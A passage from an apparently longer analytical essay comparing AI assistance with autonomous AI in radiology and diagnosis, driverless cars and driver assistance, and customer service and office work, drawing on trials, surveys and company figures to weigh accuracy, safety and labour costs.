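If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, many more cases should go to a doctor with AI, so better training could make assistance worthwhile more often. The participants hadn't used this AI for long, and the experiment tested only one narrow kind of help, a probability shown next to an image. The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that couldn't read the clinical history, so part of the doctors' remaining advantage came from access to the patient's records, which a hospital could also give to a newer system.

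### Whole diagnoses, simulated and real

Newer systems work with more than a picture. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model act as a panel of doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the following results.

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference works | Doctors without them |
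|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83 percent | 36 percent | 22 percent |

On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes how the test worked. Each case started with a short summary. The system or the doctor then had to ask questions and order tests, and a second AI revealed a finding only when asked for it. This is much closer to real diagnosis than an exam question is, but nobody had to examine a frightened patient, get a clear story out of a confused one or notice that someone looked ill. The hard cases in a medical journal also have a known answer worth publishing, while many real patients have nothing seriously wrong. The doctors worked alone, without the specialists they would normally consult, and the study didn't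 follow treatment or recovery. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The study also didn't test a doctor working with MAI-DxO, but we can use the formula above to estimate how hard it would be for her to improve on the system. Suppose she solves 36 percent of the hard cases that the system gets wrong. That is generous, since those cases are probably hard for her too. She would add about 6 percentage points to its accuracy, but would lose the whole gain if she overruled the system in more than 7 percent of the cases it gets right. For the emergency cases, where doctors are stronger, the limit is about 12 percent.

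Some evidence from real patients supports the same conclusion. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed patients already treated in the same Boston hospital's emergency department. The researchers graded it at three points between arrival and admission, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. But the model worked from records written by doctors and nurses, who had already decided what to ask and what to write down. The emergency part of the study covered only 76 cases.

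### Breast screening

Breast screening shows how much AI can deliver while a doctor still looks at every mammogram. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each one. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, an AI first rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious spots.

Hernström and colleagues reported the results in 2025. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 percent, and the number of readings fell by 44 percent. False alarms hardly changed. In results published in early 2026, slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), which is some evidence against the worry that the extra cancers were harmless.

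This is a large benefit from AI that never made a final decision, but it leaves a large potential gain from autonomy. The AI group needed about 61,000 readings for 53,000 women, and nearly nine-tenths of those were the one reading that every woman still got. A programme could avoid most of these by letting the AI clear low-risk images on its own. The trial can't show whether this would be safe, because no group had its images read by AI alone.

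### Where AI may act alone

Regulators have allowed AI to read medical images on its own in a few narrow areas. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reviewing the images. In its main trial it flagged 87 percent of patients with the disease and cleared 91 percent of those without it. Patients it flags go to an eye doctor. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received approval in 2022 for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

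Utah went further in January 2026, when it let an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The scheme started with about 190 common drugs and excluded injections, drugs for attention deficit disorder and painkillers with a risk of abuse. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI could continue alone.

All three schemes let AI finish the routine cases and send the others to a doctor, which is close to what Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Autonomy is also most attractive where patients would otherwise see no doctor. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and some of them can be screened with a camera in a family doctor's office. The AI can help these patients even if it is no better than a specialist.

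Most medical AI still only supports a doctor, partly because of billing and liability. American insurers generally pay for a doctor to interpret an image, so a hospital that removes the doctor saves a salary but can lose the fee. Autonomous eye screening became easier to sell after it received its own billing code in 2021. If a doctor signs the report, her insurer covers much of the risk, whereas a hospital that lets software decide may have to carry it alone. The hospital may therefore prefer to keep the doctor even if the doctor and the AI together make more mistakes than the AI would alone. Makers of autonomous systems have had to take on some of this risk themselves. The company behind LumineticsCore accepts liability for its diagnoses, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI.

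### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said, "We should stop training radiologists now," because he expected AI to overtake them within five years. AI did overtake them on some tasks, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, and radiologists' pay had risen by almost half in ten years.

A 2013 study of hospital radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36 percent of their time reading images and the rest on work such as performing procedures, advising other doctors and teaching. By the formula for the human bottleneck, even instant and perfect reading would let each radiologist do at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6 times, as much. If faster and cheaper reading leads doctors to order more scans, hospitals could easily need as many radiologists as before. Agarwal and colleagues similarly argue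 that AI may replace a radiologist on a particular diagnosis and still complement her in the job as a whole.

Many approved tools also look for only one or a few diseases, so a person still has to check the image for everything else. Together with the rules on payment and liability, this explains why radiologists are still employed, whether or not they improve the AI's answer on every scan. Hinton's forecast was wrong mainly because he treated the job as a single task.

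### Keeping a doctor for accountability

Someone could accept all the evidence on accuracy and still want a doctor to decide, because a patient should be able to hold a person responsible. This is reasonable if it leads to few enough extra errors. Suppose an AI alone misses 10 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and a doctor who uses it misses 12. Some patients might accept two more missed diagnoses in order to have a responsible doctor, but they should at least know about them, and few would accept 20 more.

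How much accountability they get in return depends on what they want it to do. Compensation doesn't require a doctor, as the insurance for autonomous systems shows. Responsibility might also make doctors more careful, but Agarwal and colleagues offered money for accuracy to randomly chosen radiologists and found no significant effect on their results. This is only weak evidence, because a lawsuit is a stronger motive than a bonus. But the radiologists' main problem was misjudging how much the AI's estimate should change their minds, which trying harder doesn't fix. A doctor is only formally responsible if she approves hundreds of reports a day without time to check them, or has lost the skill to check them.

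The argument is stronger for choices about values. Whether to operate on a slow-growing cancer depends on what the patient fears and hopes for, so an AI's diagnostic score isn't enough to decide it. The radiologists in the experiment typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease, but a patient might weigh the two differently. A doctor can discuss the choice with her even if the AI made the diagnosis.

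Safety is another reason to keep people involved, and average accuracy doesn't capture it. An AI that does well in trials can fail badly after a software update or with a new scanner, and it can make the same mistake in thousands of patients before anyone notices. A hospital needs people who watch for such failures and can switch the system off, but they don't have to approve every diagnosis. They can check a random sample and compare diagnoses with what later happens to patients.

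If a missed diagnosis costs $200,000 and a doctor's reading costs $10, the reading pays for itself if it prevents one missed diagnosis in 20,000 scans, provided that it doesn't add other mistakes. At those prices, a hospital should keep doctors on every kind of case where they improve the result even slightly. In the X-ray experiment, these were the cases where the AI was unsure.

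## Driving: driver assistance and driverless cars

A driver who supervises a car may have only seconds to notice a mistake and correct it, while a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis can take her time. Companies have tried two ways to remove the driver. Tesla sells cars with driver assistance and aims to improve the software until nobody has to supervise it. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, gave up on assistance early and now runs driverless taxis in limited areas.

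### Levels of automation

The engineering body SAE International divides driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road at all times, ready to take over |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
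| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

At Level 3, the car takes over watching the road from the driver. At Level 4, the car also has to deal with its own failures. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and no car has reached Level 5.

Carmakers call Level 2 "driver assistance", but it works like a supervised agent, because the car drives and a person checks it. Automatic emergency braking is closer to assistance in the strict sense, because the person drives and the system monitors for mistakes.

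### Why Google gave up its highway assistant

Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how, in the autumn of 2012, Google lent Lexus cars with its software to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time, and they knew they were on camera.

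They all found the commute less tiring, and one woman suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they soon stopped paying attention. One man turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Arkansas Online (2017) reports more extreme behaviour described by two former engineers, including employees climbing into the back seat. A company spokesman disputed their accounts but agreed that "egregious" behaviour had helped to end the test. A couple of days after a driver took a nap, Google decided to focus on cars that need no human intervention, according to a Reuters report quoted by CleanTechnica (2017).

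The *handover problem* is that a driver who has stopped paying attention can't take control quickly or well. Waymo's account cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds. Even after responding, the driver may not know what is happening around the car.

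Better software can make this worse. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its wary driver corrects 99 percent of these mistakes, leaving one uncorrected per 100,000 miles. If an improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and corrects 90 percent, the car is no safer, because there is still one uncorrected mistake per 100,000 miles.

The problem is worst at Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. This is probably one reason why few such cars exist. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, calls them "very rare" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

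### Which kind of assistance prevents crashes

Systems that assist a human driver have a good safety record. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that a collision warning combined with automatic braking halves rear-end crashes, while a warning alone reduces them by 27 percent. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 percent.

Level 2 systems are also common. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine, reports that more than half of the new models on the American market in 2023 offered one. But IIHS (2024) found little evidence that they prevent crashes and compared them to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. Some Nissans with such a system crashed less often on highways, but they also crashed less often on slow streets, where drivers would rarely switch it on. The system may therefore not have been the cause.

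These results fit the handover problem. People get bored when they supervise a machine and wait for it to make a mistake, which doesn't happen to a machine monitoring a person. Assistance therefore seems to make driving safer when the person keeps driving, and mainly more comfortable when the person only supervises.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis in the fleet | More than 1,300 | About 4,000 |
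| US cities with driverless rides | 7 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 10 million, perhaps including supervised ones | 271 million without a driver, up to June |

Waymo publishes its own mileage, and the research firm Sacra gives the size of Waymo's fleet. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives the city count. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) gives Tesla's mileage and a crowd-sourced estimate of its fleet. *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists the seven cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla's taxis carry no safety monitor.

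Tesla started its Robotaxi service in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July 2026 and more than one million by 3 September.

When the same software drives a whole fleet, a fault in it can take every car off the freeway at once. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Three of its cars had driven into a construction closure, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city. It had also stopped them from May to July, after similar incidents, and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, all of them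 now on ordinary streets.

Drivers use Level 2 systems mostly on highways, so for now the two technologies largely serve different roads.

### How much safer driverless cars are

The main independent study, by IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report even trivial crashes, but people often don't report theirs, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

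Waymo's own comparison is more recent and more favourable. Over 271 million miles, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers would have had on similar streets. That amounts to about 3 serious-injury crashes instead of 58.

Both comparisons exclude freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty, so they carry fewer people who could be injured. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Tesla or any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

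The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so comparing Waymo with that average doesn't show how much autonomy adds to good assistance. Waymo's breakdown of crashes by type allows a rough estimate. Average drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with injuries over the same distance, including 169 rear-end crashes and 93 with pedestrians. If automatic braking prevented half of the rear-end crashes and 27 percent of those with pedestrians, it would avoid about 110 crashes, or about 13 percent of the 841 that Waymo avoided. Even if it prevented every crash of both types, the share would be only 31 percent. The largest part of Waymo's advantage is at intersections, where it had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with 404 expected for average drivers.

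This estimate leaves out other kinds of assistance, such as lane-keeping, and some of the human-driven cars in the average already brake automatically. But the gap is large enough that a more careful estimate would probably also favour driverless cars per mile.

Because few cars are driverless, driver assistance has almost certainly prevented far more crashes so far than driverless cars have, although it prevents fewer per mile. In the IIHS study, Waymo avoided about 140 reportable crashes. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places, which at their average crash rate means about 900,000 crashes. An assistance feature that prevented one in a thousand of those would have avoided about 900.

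### What requires an empty driver's seat

Assistance can't reduce the labour cost of a taxi, because the driver still has to be there. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles and gave 4.08 million rides, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is 8.2 miles per ride, with a passenger aboard for only 4.25 of them. Waymo's staff helped cars remotely about 4 times per 100 rides.

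We estimate the average fare at about $17 by dividing Waymo's weekly revenue by its weekly rides. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue in February 2026 was running at $355 million a year, or about $6.8 million a week, and Waymo (2026) reported 400,000 weekly rides that month. For the other inputs, we assume that a human driver costs $20 an hour, the car averages 15 miles an hour, and each remote intervention takes five minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time.

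| | Per ride | Per mile driven | Per mile with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $17.00 | $2.10 | $4.00 |
| Human driver | $10.90 | $1.33 | $2.56 |
| Remote help | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.02 |

In this real example of autonomous AI with a person on call, remote help costs less than 1 percent of the fare, while a human driver would cost nearly two-thirds of it. A firm that paid drivers would presumably let its cars travel empty less often, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

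The saving hasn't made the business profitable. Hong reports that Waymo accounts for much of Alphabet's Other Bets division, which lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million. Driverless cars need expensive sensors, and the division is paying for development and expansion into new cities.

Driverless cars have some benefits that assisted driving can't provide. Level 2 doesn't help someone who isn't allowed to drive. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the head of the Epilepsy Foundation Texas, a partner of the company, describes driverless cars as a new way for people with conditions such as epilepsy to travel independently. A driverless car can also work longer than one person's shift. Waymo's 4,000 cars give 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 rides per car per day. At the distances and speed above, that takes each car nearly ten hours of driving a day.

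### Did assistance delay driverless cars or pay for them?

Waymo owes little to driver assistance. Its money came from outside investors and its parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from Google's services. They provided $5.6 billion in one funding round (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*). In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion, of which Alphabet was expected to provide $13 billion (Bloomberg, 2026, *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand*). Waymo also borrowed $5 billion in October 2026.

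Driver assistance has given Tesla both money and data. Customers pay for the cars and the assistance software, and their cars record everyday driving, including rare events that a small test fleet might not encounter for years. When a driver takes over, engineers learn where the software may have gone wrong. Tesla collects this data at little extra cost, though other road users bear some of the risk while drivers supervise imperfect software. Kothari notes that shareholders have tied Elon Musk's pay to targets of 10 million subscriptions to supervised driving and one million robotaxis.

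Tesla's taxis suggest that step-by-step improvements to driver assistance can produce a driverless car, though Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, argued in 2015 that they never would. Tesla had data from its customers' driving, but Waymo still got there first, opening its driverless service to the public in 2020. Tesla took about a year and a half to reach 10 million miles, compared with ten years for Waymo, but it also started with much better AI, so we can't tell how much the data helped. Such data is also necessarily incomplete, because once a driver intervenes, nobody can observe what the car would have done next.

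Other carmakers moved money in the opposite direction. In 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, a driverless-car company it owned with Volkswagen, and shifted its spending to driver assistance. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise and moved the technical work to assistance for private cars. Assistance probably made it easier for both companies to abandon driverless taxis when these looked expensive and distant, because they still had a product to improve.

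Interest has returned now that driverless taxis work at scale. According to *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026), Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to driverless cars over the coming years. Uber's drivers already have access to Level 2 cars, but these don't reduce the labour cost of a ride.

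## Customer service and office work: how far firms have moved from assistants to agents

In customer service, a firm can use AI in the same queue of chats as an assistant that drafts replies for a worker to send or as an agent that answers the customer itself. Agents followed assistants quickly at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, which gave all its support workers an AI assistant in February 2024 and a supervised agent in September. Trials there suggest that the assistant had delivered only about a quarter of its potential time savings before the company introduced the agent.

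### What suggested replies achieved

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers for a company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the economists could compare workers who had it with others still waiting for it, though this wasn't a randomised trial.

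The least skilled and least experienced workers gained the most, about 30 percent. With the assistant, workers two months into the job did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers also seem to have learned from the suggestions, because they stayed more productive than before even when the tool was down.

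A randomised trial at Taobao, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It covered 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job. For four weeks, about half had an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. The assistant shortened chats by only 1.1 percent. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. Workers who had earned the highest ratings before the trial did worse with the assistant, apparently because they spent more time away in other chats.

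The effect was small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about 22 percent of chats. The assistant also helped mainly at the start of a chat, when workers were identifying the problem. This step took an average of 36 seconds out of nearly eight minutes, so even instant identification would have shortened the average chat by less than 8 percent. Technical support for business software involves longer and more complex conversations, where an assistant can contribute more.

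### When the AI answers the customer

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial at Taobao, from August 2024. This time the AI answered customers itself, while a worker supervised and could take over. A monitoring program also prompted the worker to step in when a chat seemed to be going wrong. Of the 647 workers in the trial, 302 had the agent. Only 5.8 percent of chats were standard enough for the agent to handle, and the same workers handled the rest without its help.

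Overall, chats became 3.2 percent shorter, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts. The chats that the AI could handle became 16.8 percent shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points out of 5. The workers' other chats became 1.8 percent shorter and received slightly better ratings, because workers switched away from them less often. These made up 94 percent of all chats, so more than half of the time saved probably came from chats that the agent was not involved in.

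The next table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that a worker handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in chat time | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35 percent | −65 percent | −0.86 |
| The program called a worker because the problem was too hard | 44 percent | +19 percent | No clear change |
| A worker took over unprompted | 12 percent | +10 percent | −0.52 |
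| The program called a worker because the customer was upset | 9 percent | +41 percent | −0.93 |

If all four groups would otherwise have taken equally long, the extra time in the last three cancelled more than half of the time saved in the first.

Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely to return with the same problem, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as often as a worker would have. They still gave much lower ratings, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how the AI communicated. The comparison probably overstates the AI's performance, since chats that never needed a worker to step in were presumably easier than they first looked.

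Supervision worked worst when workers stepped in late. When they took over from the AI with a customer who was already upset, they replied more slowly, wrote less and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. The researchers think this was because the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation.

Both trials took place in 2024 and used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Current agents should need human help less often and be able to handle more than 6 percent of chats, so the trials are better evidence about supervision than about how well agents work now.

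### Questions that nobody would have answered

Autonomous agents can also serve customers whom a firm wouldn't pay staff to help. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied an international online retailer that had too few staff to answer questions from people who hadn't bought anything yet. These customers normally got an automatic message saying that no help was available. In September and October 2023, the retailer randomly gave about two-thirds of 44,614 customers a chatbot instead, and their spending rose by 16.3 percent.

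To get this gain from an assistant, the retailer would have had to hire people to use it. But the trial compared the chatbot only with an automatic message, so it doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a person.

The same retailer tested an agent against people in disputes over card payments, and the agent's success rate was 15 percent higher. The human team had only three to five people, who used standard templates for most cases. In another trial, AI translation helped support staff in the Philippines talk to customers who didn't speak English, and customer satisfaction rose by 5.2 percent. The retailer's own analysts produced both figures.

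### Klarna and Salesforce

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm that seemed to change its mind. It had claimed that its AI customer service agent did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring freelance support staff. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes this as Klarna scaling down its AI.

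Klarna seems to have added people for difficult cases and kept its AI agent for routine ones. Its CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the agent still handled 1.3 million requests a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people, and that the new staff were for more demanding conversations, according to OODA Loop. In November 2025 the company said the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved about $60 million, CXM (2025) reports.

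At 1.3 million requests a month, each of the 800 people would have to handle nearly 80 every working day. That is plausible for short, simple chats, but the 800 figure holds only if each request would otherwise have needed a person. Service quality is harder to judge, because Klarna says customers are as satisfied with the agent as with people, while an analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive says they complained about generic answers. According to Computer Weekly, Klarna's total workforce fell from about 5,500 in 2022 to below 3,000 in 2025 while its quarterly revenue doubled, but those figures cover every department, and one agent can't account for the whole change.

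Salesforce sells customer service agents and uses them for its own customers. *Autonomous AI agents in customer support*, a comparison by CoSupport AI, another company in the business, reports that Salesforce says its agents resolve between 63 and 85 percent of requests. The 63 percent figure counts conversations in which the agent answered the question, and leaves out those that customers abandoned or the agent passed on. The 85 percent figure covers queries handled "without a human", which might include customers who gave up.

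Resolution rates also depend on which requests a company counts. Taobao's agent finished 35 percent of its chats alone, but that was only about 2 percent of all chats. *Narrative Violation*, from the venture capital firm a16z, estimates that AI fully resolves about 35 percent of support requests from consumers and 15 percent of those from businesses. a16z invests in AI companies and has little reason to understate these numbers, so Salesforce's rates are probably not typical.

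### What the surveys can show

In their McKinsey survey of August 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40 percent of large organisations are scaling up agents. They count any organisation that does so in at least one function, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work agents do. It also relies on respondents' descriptions of their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

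Survey respondents' predictions about jobs have been unreliable. In the previous survey, 32 percent expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share now report that it did. This year 39 percent expect a reduction.

Other surveys suggest that firms have become more cautious about autonomy. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of firms that use autonomous agents. The share that let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. In August, 32 percent already allowed this for some low-risk changes and 24 percent were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

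VentureBeat surveyed 140 people in August, about 118 of them at firms with autonomous agents. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the 56 percent figure by about 9 points in either direction. A larger problem is that the July and August respondents were different groups of self-selected readers and panel members. The share also fell among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88 to 61 percent, so a different mix of job titles doesn't explain the drop. But few firms change such a policy within a month, so other differences between the two groups probably account for much of the drop.

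The firms have reason to be cautious. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61 percent had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and often found AI most valuable when they reorganised work around it. Huxiu's Chinese summary, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), adds that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. Nine had cut outsourced work such as software development and customer service, and only two had laid people off because AI had made their jobs unnecessary. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are probably ahead of most firms. Their answers also suggest that layoffs are a poor measure of automation, because a company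 can hand work to AI by not filling a vacancy or not renewing a contract.

### Who delegates to Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index measures use directly by classifying what people do with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or asks for feedback. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues analysed more than 4 million conversations for the first report. Anthropic added requests from businesses and developers that build Claude into their own software in September 2025, and updated the comparison in January 2026.

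| Report | Automation among chat users | Automation in customers' own software |
|---|---|---|
| First report, early 2025 | 43 percent | Not measured |
| September 2025 | About 50 percent | 77 percent |
| January 2026 | Just under 50 percent | Still dominant |

Automation in this sense includes much more than autonomous agents. Someone who asks Claude to translate a letter and then reads the translation carefully counts as automating. The figures also do not show whether an employee checks what Claude returns to a firm's software. But the gap between 50 and 77 percent suggests that firms delegate more when they build AI into a process than individuals do when they chat with it.

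The balance among chat users changed little, partly because delegation moved to other products. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that most use a year earlier had been conversation, but that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks in Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for work other than coding. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more when doing the same kind of work. For example, when people produce a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single instruction.

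Better models explain only part of this. Even with the same model, Sonnet, Claude has 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code. People who write blog posts with a coding agent are unusual, and may be more willing to delegate with any tool. Still, the result suggests that firms could get much more autonomy from models they already use by switching products.

Anthropic has gone further than most firms. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents its employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools. But people's attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week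 to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

### The gap between capability and use

Most workers use AI for far fewer tasks than it could do. The June report compares three measures across occupations: the share of tasks that a language model could do in theory, the share that Claude users say AI could already do alone, and the share that people are observed doing with Claude. The theoretical share is generally the highest and the observed share the lowest.

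The size of the gap is uncertain. The theoretical measure is an upper limit that ignores cost and reliability. The users' estimates come from a survey of about 9,700 people who use Claude regularly. Of these, 30 percent work in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers. They may know more than most people about what AI can do, but their jobs may also suit it better.

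Part of the gap also reflects sensible decisions, such as holding back an agent that passes internal tests and then fails with customers. About 20 percent of respondents to the McKinsey survey said running costs limited their use of AI. Experienced workers in Anthropic's survey were especially likely to say AI would never be able to handle trust and managing people. Better models could remove some of these obstacles, but removing others depends on firms reorganising their work.

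### How much firms had gained from assistants

Taobao provides the clearest measure of how much a firm had benefited from an assistant before it adopted agents. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, but Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would shorten them by 4.1 percent. Taobao had therefore achieved about a quarter of the potential time saving when the trial ended, half a year before it gave every worker a supervised agent. That share may have grown during those six months, since workers used the assistant more as the trial went on. The 4.1 percent estimate assumes that workers who ignored the suggestions would have gained as much as those who used them, which is doubtful for the best workers.

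The agent could handle only one chat in 17, but it cut chat time by 3.2 percent, nearly as much as the assistant might have saved with full use. The comparison is rough because the two trials involved different workers and a different mix of chats, but the agent became useful before Taobao had captured all the gains from the assistant.

The software company studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already realised a 15 percent gain with a GPT-3 assistant. If other firms could have achieved a similar gain, many of them moved on to agents while most of it was still available from assistants. In coding, by contrast, early autocomplete may already have delivered nearly all the extra software releases that faster code-writing could bring.

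Most of the evidence on office work in general is self-reported. In the McKinsey survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had affected their organisation's profits at all, about the same share as a year earlier. Some of the personal gains may be imaginary, as they were in METR's first coding trial. Others create work for colleagues. Huxiu describes employees who sent IT staff seven pages of AI-written instructions, which they then had to decipher.

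Workers may also keep some of the benefit. An executive in Anthropic's interviews found that employees hid how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. Profits don't include the time workers keep or the gains that competition passes on to customers, so assistance has probably delivered more than the 37 percent figure suggests. But most organisations can't yet show a financial return from AI, and the large ones among them are already rolling out agents.

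## Whether gains from assistance weaken the pressure for autonomy

Taobao adopted agents before it had exhausted what its assistant could do. This doesn't settle whether assistance reduces the incentive to go further, since firms might have moved even faster without it. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A firm can't capture the same gain twice, so whatever assistance already saves is no reason to adopt autonomous agents.
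2. Assistance captures most of the gain, so the remaining gain from autonomy is small.
3. Removing the person adds costs, because nobody catches the AI's errors.
4. Buyers weigh the remaining gain against these costs.

If all four are true, pressure for autonomy should fall as assistance improves.

### When the amount of work is fixed

Suppose a job takes 10 hours at $50 an hour, and a firm has 200 such jobs a year, enough for one full-time worker.

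| | Human time per job | Human cost per job | Human cost of 200 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 hours | $500 | $100,000 |
| AI does 80 percent | 2 hours | $100 | $20,000 |
| AI does 95 percent | 30 minutes | $25 | $5,000 |

The last column is also the most that the firm could save by removing the person. Better assistance cuts that amount from $20,000 to $5,000, and autonomy saves money only if unchecked errors cost less than the remaining amount. If a serious error costs $2,000, removing the person from a job that still needs $100 of human work saves money as long as it raises the chance of an error by less than 5 percentage points. If the job needs only $25 of human work, the limit is 1.25 points.

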